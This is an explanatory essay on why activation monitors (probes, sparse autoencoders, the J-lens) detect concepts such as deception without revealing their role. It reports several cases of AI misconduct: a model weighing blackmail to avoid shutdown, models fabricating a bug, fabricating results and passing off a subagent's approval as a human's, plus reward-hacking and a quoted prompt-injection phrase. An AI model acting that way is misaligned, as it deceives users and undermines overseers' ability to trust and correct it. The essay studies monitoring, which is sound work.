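# The binding problem in activation monitoring: why detecting a concept does not reveal its role

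## What an activation monitor reads and what it leaves open

An activation monitor is a program that scores a language model's internal state while the model runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The internal state consists of activations, which are long vectors of numbers that the model computes between taking in a text and producing the next word. The operator picks a concept to look for, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack, and the monitor estimates from the activations whether the model's current state is related to that concept.

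The concept of deception can be active in a model for different reasons. The model may be summarising a novel about a con man, responding to a user's story that looks like a lie, about to refuse to write a phishing email, or about to mislead someone. Only in the last case is the model itself deceiving anybody. A monitor that detects only that the concept is active can't distinguish these cases. This is the binding problem in activation monitoring. The name comes from cognitive science, where it refers to the question of how the brain keeps track of which colour belongs to which shape if some cells respond to red and green and others to squares and circles.

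Activation monitors are already in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for cyberattack requests and reports that its findings informed Google's deployment of such monitors in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, underneath a reviewing model, an investigating agent and human responders. One attraction is cost, since the model computes its activations anyway, whereas running a second language model of similar ability on every exchange could double the bill. A newer reason, which Lindsey (2026) gives on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text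 may catch less.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it passes a vector, the residual stream, up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. At the bottom of the stack, the vector holds little more than the identity of the token. At the top, the model multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and uses those scores to pick the next token. Most monitors read the activation $h$, which is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token.

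Much of the research on these vectors starts from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. A direction that researchers take to stand for a concept is a feature. If $w$ is a vector pointing in that direction, the feature is active when the dot product of $w$ and $h$ exceeds some threshold $\tau$:

$$w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d > \tau$$

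This example uses activations with three entries, though real ones have thousands. Let $w = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and $\tau = 1.5$. The activation $(2,\ 1,\ -1)$ gives $1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0$, so the feature is active. The activation $(0.4,\ 2.2,\ 5)$ also gives $0.24 + 1.76 + 0 = 2.0$. The two vectors are very different but get the same score because the dot product discards everything in $h$ that is at right angles to $w$. Every classifier discards some information, which is not a defect in itself, but it becomes one if the discarded part distinguishes planning a fraud from reading about one.

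### Three ways of finding a direction

A linear probe gets its direction from labelled examples. Researchers collect texts of two sorts, say harmful and harmless requests, run the model on them, store the activations, and fit $w$ so that the dot product comes out high for one pile and low for the other. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues test, the score of a text with $n$ tokens is the average over its tokens,

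$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

and the monitor squeezes this number, plus a constant, into the range from 0 to 1 and compares it with the threshold. Newer probes are more elaborate. The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built for the company Reflection AI, is a small network of about 350,000 trainable numbers that carries a memory of the conversation from token to token. Its last step is still linear: at each token it computes $w \cdot u + b$, where $u$ summarises the activations so far and $b$ is a constant.

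What a probe detects depends on how its two sets of training examples differ. Researchers name a "deception probe" or "harm probe" after the difference they intended. If every harmful example is also rude, a direction for rudeness will do nearly as well in training as one for harm, and the fitting procedure does not favour the intended direction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels to begin with. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

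$$\hat{h} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(h) = \max(0,\ w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(h)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Because of the $\max$, feature $i$ is active exactly when $w_i \cdot h > -b_i$, which is the same test as before with a learned threshold. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

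The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, someone has to guess what the texts that activate it have in common. There are far too many features for people to do this, so researchers use another language model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that there are no correct answers to check these labels against, and that the scores used to grade them usually come from language models too. One failure they catalogue is a label that misses the context the examples share, such as their topic or tone. A feature that responds to liars in film dialogue could therefore be labelled simply "deception". The label would then be a poor guide to what an alarm on that feature means, even though the feature itself may be quite specific.

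The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes its directions from the model's own outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced it in July 2026, asks of an activation which words it disposes the model to say, now or later. Suppose one nudges the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and at later ones. The table of all these sensitivities, how much each number in the final vector moves per unit change in each number of $h_{\ell,t}$, is a Jacobian matrix. The lens uses its average:

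$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\ t,\ t' \ge t}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $z_{t'}$ is the final vector at position $t'$. The average runs over positions $t$, over positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over a thousand prompts $p$ that resemble pretraining text. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$, normalises the result and applies the unembedding matrix. This treats all the layers in between as a single linear step and gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The lens outputs only a list of single words ranked by score. A concept with a longer name is split up, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to join them.

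The lens averages Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with the concept's particular use in that prompt, and the lens is meant to isolate the disposition. This is sensible for reading off concepts, but it is a drawback for the binding problem, since the particular use is much of what someone monitoring the model would want to know. The activation still comes from the prompt at hand, so it may retain traces of that use, but a monitor that works from the lens's list of words can pick them up only as further words, such as "fictional" next to "blackmail".

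Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if activations followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the average, $J_\ell$, would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of the model's average future final vector. They also find that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. In most of these pairs, the later position is close to the earlier one, and the rest involve a few positions with unusually wide influence. The words in the list therefore lean towards what the model is about to say.

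Each vocabulary token has a J-lens direction, and the J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of its variance, and a monitor that works from the J-space cannot detect the rest. Experiments that edit the J-space part show that it still affects what the model reports and some of its reasoning.

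### From a score to an alarm

Two numbers measure how well a monitor's score separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags at a given threshold.

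A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at a low false-positive rate. Suppose a test has 10 dangerous cases, all scoring 0.6, and 100 harmless ones, of which 90 score 0.2 and 10 score 0.8. A dangerous case outscores a harmless one in nine pairs out of ten, so the AUROC is 0.90. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor catches every dangerous case at a false-positive rate of 10%. An operator who can tolerate only 5% has to raise the threshold above 0.8, and then the monitor catches nothing. The failure is due to the ten high-scoring harmless cases, which in a deception monitor would probably include refusals and novels about con men.

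Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored a software agent for signs that it would carry out malicious instructions planted in the results of its tools. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to do harm. Gao also points out that false alarms add up quickly over a long task, since ten independent checks at 5% each give a 40% chance of at least one. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to each token, each message or the whole task.

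Activation monitors can evidently work well on some targets. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold of the Iris Cyber Probe to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, and at that threshold it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test set.

### The argument, premise by premise

The worry about binding has the form of a short argument:

1. The monitor's score depends only on which concepts are active.
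2. A harmless state of the model and a dangerous one can have the same active concepts.
3. So the monitor gives both states the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

If the score is some function $g$ of the list of active concepts, and two states produce the same list, then $g$ returns the same value for both, whatever $g$ is. More training data or a better threshold would not separate them. To reject this conclusion, one must deny either that the score depends only on the list or that the two states produce the same list.

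Premise 2 is that harmless and dangerous states can share their concepts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example: swapping the two parties in "the model plans to deceive the user" makes the user the schemer but leaves the four concepts the same. Cases from running models are messier. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, finds evidence of an executive's affair. The J-lens list included "leverage" and "blackmail" while the model was only reading the emails, and the model never went on to blackmail anyone in this scenario, so a monitor watching for "blackmail" would have raised a false alarm. But the lists also contained "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed the patterns for words of that kind, the model threatened blackmail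 some of the time. The complete list was therefore more informative than the word "blackmail" alone. Premise 2 is safest for monitors that watch a handful of concepts, and how often two complete lists coincide is an empirical question. Trained probes can make errors even when two states are only similar. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) warns that probes for deception may misfire on villainous characters and role-play.

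Premise 1, that only the active concepts count, holds for some monitors but not others. It holds for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a chosen word appears near the top of the J-lens list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that the lens treats its contents as a flat collection of concepts. The premise also holds, at least at the last step, for a system like the one in *GAVEL* (2026), which detects a set of "Cognitive Elements" in the activations and then applies logical rules to them. A rule of the form "if A and B are both present, raise an alarm" cannot distinguish between two states that both contain A and B. The system's designers could define an element narrowly enough to include the concept's role, but then the detector for that element has to solve the binding problem first.

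A trained probe, by contrast, reads the whole activation, which contains more than a list of concepts. If the model encodes in $h$ who is deceiving whom, and that information helps the probe classify its training examples, the probe can learn to use it regardless of its label. Dawlah and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered who acts and who is acted upon almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but not from the J-space. The Iris Cyber Probe also departs from premise 1, because its memory reflects the order of events and its training data labeled harmful requests separately from the harmless replies that may follow them.

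But a probe may also detect less than its label suggests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests respond to anything beyond the words of the prompt and found that they do "only partly". The probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts written to defeat it. On an independent set of prompts, much of the advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. Access to the full activation makes it possible for a probe to read a concept's role, but finding out whether a given probe does so requires a test, ideally with minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the role.

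Concepts are also simply on or off in Premise 1, whereas real monitors use how strongly they are active. Deception might be more strongly active, on average, in a model that is about to deceive than in one that is reading about deception. The scores of the two groups would then overlap only partly, and the "cannot" in the conclusion would weaken to "can only with many errors". That would still be a problem for monitors allowed a false-alarm rate of only a few per cent.

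### Four things "role" can mean

So far, "role" has meant whatever separates the harmless state from the dangerous one. This covers four questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others. For example, even if a monitor shows that a thought of deceiving the user belongs to the model and not to a character in a story, the model may be rejecting that thought.

**Stance** is whether the concept is mentioned, attributed to someone else, recognised, refused, considered, intended or carried out. A model explaining how invoice fraud works and a model drafting a fraudulent invoice both have the concept of fraud active. Templeton and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024 when they cautioned that knowing about lies differs from lying.

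The **holder** of a state is the person, character or system it belongs to. If a model's representation of fear is active while it answers a frightened user, the fear may be the user's, because earlier Anthropic research found that the same directions encode an emotion whether the text attributes it to the user, a character or the assistant.

**Place in a relation** means who does what to whom. "The guard bribed the prisoner" and "the prisoner bribed the guard" contain the same concepts, but a different person gives the bribe in each.

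A representation's **causal role** is its effect on later computation and on the output. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers had a model work out how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the J-lens pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the pattern helped determine the answer.

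## Discussing, refusing and intending: mention and use

Philosophers of language considered the question of stance in words long before anyone could look for it in activations. A speaker can produce a word or a whole sentence without doing what people ordinarily do with it. Two distinctions describe how this happens.

### Use and mention, content and force

"Jim went to Paris" uses the name "Jim" to refer to a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to say something about the word itself. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), which also quotes a strict account of mention that W. V. Quine gave in 1940. On that account, the name inside "'Cicero' has six letters" matters no more to the sentence than the verb "let" matters to the word "letters", because the whole quotation is a single label that does not refer to the man Cicero.

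Ordinary quotation can combine mention and use. Someone who writes that Quine said quotation "has a certain anomalous feature" mentions Quine's words and also uses them to report his view. Philosophers still disagree about how to define mention precisely. Quotation marks don't reliably indicate mention either, since speech usually has none.

The other distinction is between the content of a sentence and its force, which is what the speaker does with the content, such as asserting, asking or supposing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion, C. S. Peirce contrasted "a proposition and what one does with it". Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, called this the Frege point, after the logician Gottlob Frege. Someone who says "If he lied, he will lose his job" accuses nobody of lying, but "he lied" has the same content there as in a plain accusation. With the added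 premise "he lied", it follows that he will lose his job. This inference works only if "he lied" means the same thing in both premises, although the speaker asserts it only in the second.

Geach looked for an ordinary expression that regularly marks a sentence as an assertion and, a few special cases aside, found none. Even "It is true that" doesn't work, because it can appear inside an "if" clause, and a listener who misses the "if" will mistake a supposition for an assertion. The only clue readers have is the absence of a surrounding construction such as "if", since a sentence standing alone in a work of nonfiction is probably an assertion.

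Strictly speaking, to mention a word is to talk about the word itself. A model that summarises a novel about a con man instead represents fraud without committing any, which is a matter of force, meaning what the model does with the content. Here, "mention" broadly covers both cases, and "use" means letting a concept guide one's own action.

### Text classifiers that missed the "if"

Text filters are known to mistake mention for use. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied replies that repeat a hateful or false claim in order to reject it. GPT-4, one of the best models they could test at the time, misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation as making the claim themselves. When they asked it to detect harmful content directly, it flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken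 for use and under 5% of the rest.

GPT-4 made more errors when a text contained quotation marks, the textbook sign of mention. It wrongly flagged 25% of replies to misinformation that had quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't, perhaps because people tend to quote the worst language word for word. A prompt that explained the use-mention distinction, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning cut false alarms from 8.9% to 1.6% on hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% on misinformation. Detection of real cases fell by about two percentage points. GPT-4 could evidently draw the distinction, but didn't do so reliably without such a prompt.

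Those models are long out of date, but the problem remains. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for screening prompts, warns that classifiers that rely on keywords turn away harmless users. It adds that many synthetic training sets contain too few harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, includes mention and use as one of eight families of test cases for safety evaluations. The benchmark has only 18 items so far, too few to rank models. Its most telling result is that a language model grading 54 outputs, despite being shown the expected behaviour, matched Reynolds's label on none of the outputs that Reynolds had marked as risky.

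### From sentences to activations

The Frege point applies quite well to activations. If "he lied" has the same content in an accusation and in a supposition, a model's feature for lying should be active when it reads either one. Geach's remark about "it is true that" also applies, because no entry in a bare list of concepts can determine the force of the others. Having a monitor look for "intend" or "plan" next to "deceive" in such a list would not fix this. A model can read about somebody else's intention, or deny having one, and "intend" then appears in the list with no more force than "deceive" had.

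Language models have no counterpart to Quine's sealed quotation, in which the meaning of the quoted words is closed off from the sentence around them. To translate or summarise a quoted phishing email, a model has to represent what the email offers, to whom, and what the trick is. Anyone monitoring the model's activations should therefore expect the concept of fraud to be active, even though the email is quoted.

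Quoted words can also act as instructions. A human reader does not take an order inside quotation marks as one to carry out, but a model may follow "ignore the previous instruction" when it appears on a retrieved web page. Prompt injections exploit this. Reynolds therefore distinguishes which source is entitled to direct an action from which text actually changes the response.

English has no sign for assertion, so Frege had to invent one. Training could in principle have given a model an internal equivalent, a direction that is active only when the model commits itself. Geach's argument concerns ordinary language and doesn't exclude this. There is some evidence that models track where a concept came from. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence to read while adding the vector for an unrelated word to its activations.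 At moderate strengths, in a certain range of layers, the model could report the added word as a thought and still transcribe the sentence. This result falls well short of showing that the model has a sign of commitment. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) classes quotation as metalanguage, or language about language, and calls the subject understudied in work on language models.

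### Seven stances

There are several stances between merely mentioning a concept and acting on it, and invoice fraud can illustrate all of them.

| Stance | What the model is doing | What this stance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Explaining how invoice fraud works | Fraud is the topic |
| Attribution | Summarising a trial and describing the defendant's fraud | The fraud belongs to somebody else |
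| Recognition | Checking a supplier's invoices and judging one to be forged | The model makes its own judgement about a case in front of it |
| Refusal | Declining to write a forged invoice | The judgement counts against something the model could do |
| Consideration | Comparing forgery with other ways to close a gap in the accounts | Fraud is one of the model's own options |
| Intention | Asking for the supplier's logo in order to forge an invoice | The choice is settled and other steps serve it |
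| Execution | Writing the forged invoice and sending it | The fraud is in the output |

The stages run from discussing a concept to acting on it, but a model need not pass through all of them. In one reply, a model can attribute a fraud to the user, recognise it and refuse to help. A model can also commit a fraud without intending to, for instance by copying a forged figure that it takes to be real. For an alarm, the important boundary is between refusal and consideration, because the stages up to refusal are how a well-behaved model ought to act.

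### Hard cases

Frege pointed out that an actor on a stage can speak a sentence without asserting it, as the blog post *Frege's Point* (2010) recounts. The same is true in **role-play**, as when a model plays a swindler and says "your money is safe with me", and the model's activations sometimes show this. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, and the J-lens often ranked "disclaimer" and "fictional" high at the token that opens the model's turn. Neither word ranked high there when the model spoke as Claude. But the same words appeared in conversations in which the assistant had gradually drifted away from its usual character, so they indicate a departure from that character, whether or not it is harmless. Role-play also cancels only assertion, so a model that writes a working phishing email in a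 villain's voice is still executing.

**Sarcasm** has the opposite problem, since the words look like a plan. Suppose a user proposes hiding a product defect and the model answers, "Wonderful, let's deceive everyone." François Recanati's definition, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion*, counts irony as an indirect assertion, in which the speaker means to convey something other than the literal words. Here the model conveys that the plan is bad. It is recognizing deception, and perhaps refusing to take part, but a monitor would have to detect the model's attitude to classify the reply that way.

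When a model confesses "I told you the tests had passed, and they hadn't", the lie is real and the model's own. A monitor that checked only whose lie it was would flag this honest statement. To avoid that, it would also need to detect that the lie was in the past. It also can't treat everything in an "if" clause as hypothetical. Geach noted that a phrase like "the fact that" still asserts what follows it, even inside a conditional, so "if the fact that I lied has cost you time, I'm sorry" still admits the lie.

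The hardest case is a plan that the model considers and then drops, and the staged blackmail scenario with Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes close to one. As the model read that the executive would shut it down, the lens showed words like "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". Just before the model's turn began, the list contained "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". The Anthropic researchers read this as the model considering coercion, although the words might also reflect its recognition of where such a plot usually leads. The model never attempted blackmail until the researchers suppressed words like "fake" and "fictional", and even then it did so in only 13 of 180 runs and mostly declined on ethical grounds. An alarm in the runs without suppression would be false if the operator wants to catch only attempted blackmail, but arguably correct if the operator also wants to know when the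 model considers it. The 13 runs are a reason to monitor for both.

### The same word in two audits

The J-lens audits of Claude models include two cases in which "fake" appears for different reasons. In the first, a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing agent told the model to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up recent interpretability research, and the agent returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. At a position inside these results, the top J-lens words were "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". The model left the results out of its answer, and the researchers conclude that it had correctly identified a prompt injection.

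Claude Opus 4.6 failed at its task of finding a bug in an operating system kernel, then decided to insert one itself and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model's text turned towards this decision and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. "Fake" then stayed in the readout while the model wavered between fabricating a bug and making another honest attempt to find one.

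The most obvious difference is position. With Opus 4.5, "fake" appears on text returned by a tool, and with Opus 4.6 it appears on a verb for the model's own next action. A monitor can check this easily because the software records where each token came from. But position isn't decisive. A model may write "these results look fake" in its own turn without faking anything, and its own reactions can also form on text it is still reading. For example, when a user reports having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the middle of the user's sentence.

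The neighbouring words also differ. "Injection" and "poison" suggest an attack from outside, while "panic" suggests trouble of the model's own. But in another audit, Opus 4.6 had a subagent approve an action and then presented the approval as a human's. While it composed the message, the lens showed "fake" and "fraud", the same words that had appeared when a different model recognised a deception.

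The model's subsequent behavior is the best guide to a concept's role, although it comes late, and in the Opus 4.5 case it complicates the interpretation. The model left out the planted results and also reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. A monitor that classified "fake" as recognition and cleared the episode would have missed this fabrication. "Honest", "truth" and "disclosure" appeared in the lens output only when the user asked whether the model had seen the results.

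In both audits, "fake" accurately describes an object: the search results in one and the bug in the other. The word doesn't identify who faked them, so readers have to learn the intention from the transcript. Because the researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, the examples can't show how often position or neighbouring words would sort such cases correctly.

### Harm and refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harm has a separate direction, although many people had taken the refusal direction to represent harm.

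They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the fixed marker tokens that the chat software adds before the reply. At each position they found two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it answered. Harmful requests that the model mistakenly answered lay nearer the first cluster at the end of the instruction, but nearer the second just before the reply. Harmless requests that it mistakenly refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position seemed to reflect whether the request was harmful, and the later one whether the model would refuse it.

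The model's assessment of harm might, however, have changed between the two positions, as Zhao and colleagues concede in their summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. To test this, they appended a question to harmless requests, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A "No", which sounds like a refusal, therefore meant that the request was harmless. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, and the experiment remains good evidence that a model can represent harm without being about to refuse.

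A monitor built on the harm direction, Latent Guard, was meant to catch requests that the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the idea on 15 models. They needed a way to tell a judgement about the request from the model's plan to refuse, and used the requests on which two models $A$ and $B$ disagree. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that $A$'s harm score ranks a request that $A$ refused above one that $A$ answered, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for $B$. Then

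$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Suppose $A$ refuses a request about locks and answers one about medicines, and $B$ does the reverse. If both scores only reflect how harmful the requests look, both might rank the lock request higher. That fits $A$'s refusal and contradicts $B$'s, so $\Pi = 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. If each score follows its own model's decision, $\Pi = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The median was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply, which supports the separation that Zhao and colleagues had reported. (The model's own probability of opening with a refusal, which is about as pure a measure of the plan as one can get, reached only 0.45.)

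The harm reading did badly as a monitor. On requests reworded to look more or less harmful than they were, a classifier that only weighs words and word pairs ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in every model. Mishra and colleagues also set each monitor to raise as many false alarms as the model's own refusals did. The models refused 32% of the harmful requests, while Latent Guard caught 23% when read at the end of the instruction and 44% when read just before the reply. But the later reading tracks the refusal decision, and part of its gain came from unusually worded refusals that the scoring rule had counted as answers. A score that tracks the plan to refuse can't catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer. Recognition and refusal are thus separable in the activations, but so far the independent reading of harm is too sensitive to wording to add much.

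An active refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal either. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of the replies were incoherent, so the model often neither refused nor helped. The persona direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so adding it doesn't just subtract refusal. Adding the refusal direction at an early layer didn't restore refusals, while adding it at two late layers restored them to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal and the persona blocks its expression.

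The study's main evidence is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%. But the study had added the direction at that same layer, so removing it there mostly undid the addition. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, and this restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there changed nothing. The study covers two small models. If the result holds more widely, a monitor that detects a refusal forming in the middle layers should not yet clear the request.

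### Whether intention is there to be read

Intention, unlike refusal, has no plain sign in behaviour, and one objection to monitoring for it is that nothing inside the model has to correspond to it. On this view, to say that a system intends something is to describe the whole system in a way that helps predict what it will do, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. Such a description can be right without matching any one part of the system. For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves prefers one move to another, but the preference comes from the search as a whole. Looking for an intention vector may therefore be what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, like seeing all of a university's colleges and libraries and then asking where the university is.

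Deceptive intention looks especially vulnerable to this objection because it combines beliefs about the facts, beliefs about what the other person believes, a goal, and conduct that would change if any of those beliefs or the goal did.

Refusal is a fair counterexample to the sweeping version of the objection. People say that a model "decided to refuse", and a single direction in its activations largely controls whether it does. But success with refusal is weak evidence about intention, because developers repeatedly train models to refuse, often in stock phrases, and don't train them to scheme in a standard way.

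A better reply is that the network must implement its plans somehow, and a probe only has to detect a pattern that accompanies them, even if that pattern is spread over many components. This seems right to me, though incomplete.

The difficulty shifts to labelling the training data. Someone has to decide which examples show an intention to deceive, and can judge this only from behaviour or from scenarios written for the purpose. A new plan to deceive may lack the features that distinguish those examples.

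Researchers can also look for the components of deceptive intention separately, since a model may have a simple internal representation of the user's beliefs even if it has no such representation of deceptive intention. Detecting a component would not by itself suggest deception, however, because a model also needs to represent the user's beliefs in order to teach.

One of the J-lens experiments suggests that a disposition to deceive can leave a readable trace, though an ambiguous one. It examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" as the reply began, while for an untouched version of the model it showed words like "code" and "request". But many of the words about deception were already present at an earlier stage, when the model had only read documents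 describing the cheats, before the training that taught it to cheat. At that stage they may have reflected its reading. They became more frequent as the model learned to cheat and less frequent after safety training, so they probably track the disposition to some extent.

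## Who does what to whom: why a list of concepts cannot say

Matching colours to shapes, the problem that gave the binding problem its name, is a simpler version of working out who does what to whom. A red square next to a blue circle activates the same groups of cells as a blue square next to a red circle, so you can't tell from a list of the active groups which scene is in view.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of this argument for neural networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. Christoph von der Malsburg raised it for the brain in 1981, and they cite his 1986 paper for the name "superposition catastrophe". In the 1990s the psychologist Anne Treisman and others described further binding problems in perception, such as picking out one voice in a crowd. Greff and colleagues group language with the cognitive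 versions of the problem, where the mind has to match a word or idea to its place in a larger structure.

One proposed solution for the brain relies on timing. If the cells for red and square fire together at one moment, and the cells for blue and circle fire together at another, the timing shows which colour goes with which shape. A language model's activations have no firing times, so this solution does not apply to them. Another proposal is to have a separate cell for each combination, such as red squares. That removes the ambiguity, but Greff and colleagues object that features specific to one object lack a common format, which makes objects hard to compare. For example, a cell for red squares and a cell for red circles have nothing in common to indicate that both objects are red.

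### The same sum for opposite sentences

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a similar problem about sentences as an objection to connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that pass activity to one another. They argued that anyone who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Sentences make this easy to explain, because "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary" and can change places with "John". A network unit labelled "John loves Mary" has no such parts, although its label does.

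Language models would face this problem in a sharp form if they represented a sentence by adding up feature vectors. Let $m$, $u$ and $d$ be the vectors for the model, the user and deceiving. Then "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model" become

$$h_1 = m + d + u, \qquad h_2 = u + d + m$$

Addition ignores order, so $h_1 = h_2$. With $m = (1,0,0)$, $u = (0,1,0)$ and $d = (0,0,1)$, both sentences give $(1,1,1)$. Here the activations are identical, not just the lists of concepts, so even a large neural network that takes every entry as input can't distinguish the two sentences. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the same point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

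A probe could separate the two cases if the model always gave the agent double weight, since the sums would then be $2m + d + u$ and $m + d + 2u$. This is a poor solution because each weight would have to reflect both who acts and how strongly the concept is active, so a passage mostly about the user might look like one in which the user deceives the model.

Language models evidently do more than add. They can answer the question "who deceived whom?", which would be impossible if the two sentences produced identical activations throughout. The argument still applies to one step in a common kind of monitor, the linear probe that averages its scores over tokens. Averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation once:

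$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} w \cdot h_j = w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} h_j\Big)$$

If each token's activation held only that token's concept, the average would be the same for both sentences. A probe that reads this average can detect who deceives whom only if earlier layers have mixed information about each entity's role into the activations.

### Marking each entity with its role

A model could do this by transforming each entity's vector according to its role before adding the vectors together. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme with two fixed matrices, here $A$ for agents and $B$ for patients (those the action is done to). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become $Am + Bu$ and $Au + Bm$, which generally differ. Wattenberg and Viégas note that this is very similar, though not identical, to the output of an attention layer, the part of a language model that copies information between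 tokens.

The network then has two directions for every entity, such as $Am$ for the model as agent and $Bm$ for the model as patient. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features and expect that a sparse autoencoder would find both. If someone labelled both "model", the labels would lose a distinction the autoencoder had captured.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had already considered features like "John-agent" and "Mary-patient", and found that they break down when there are two relations at once. Compare these sentences:

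- The contractor deceives the user and the model warns the auditor.
- The model deceives the user and the contractor warns the auditor.

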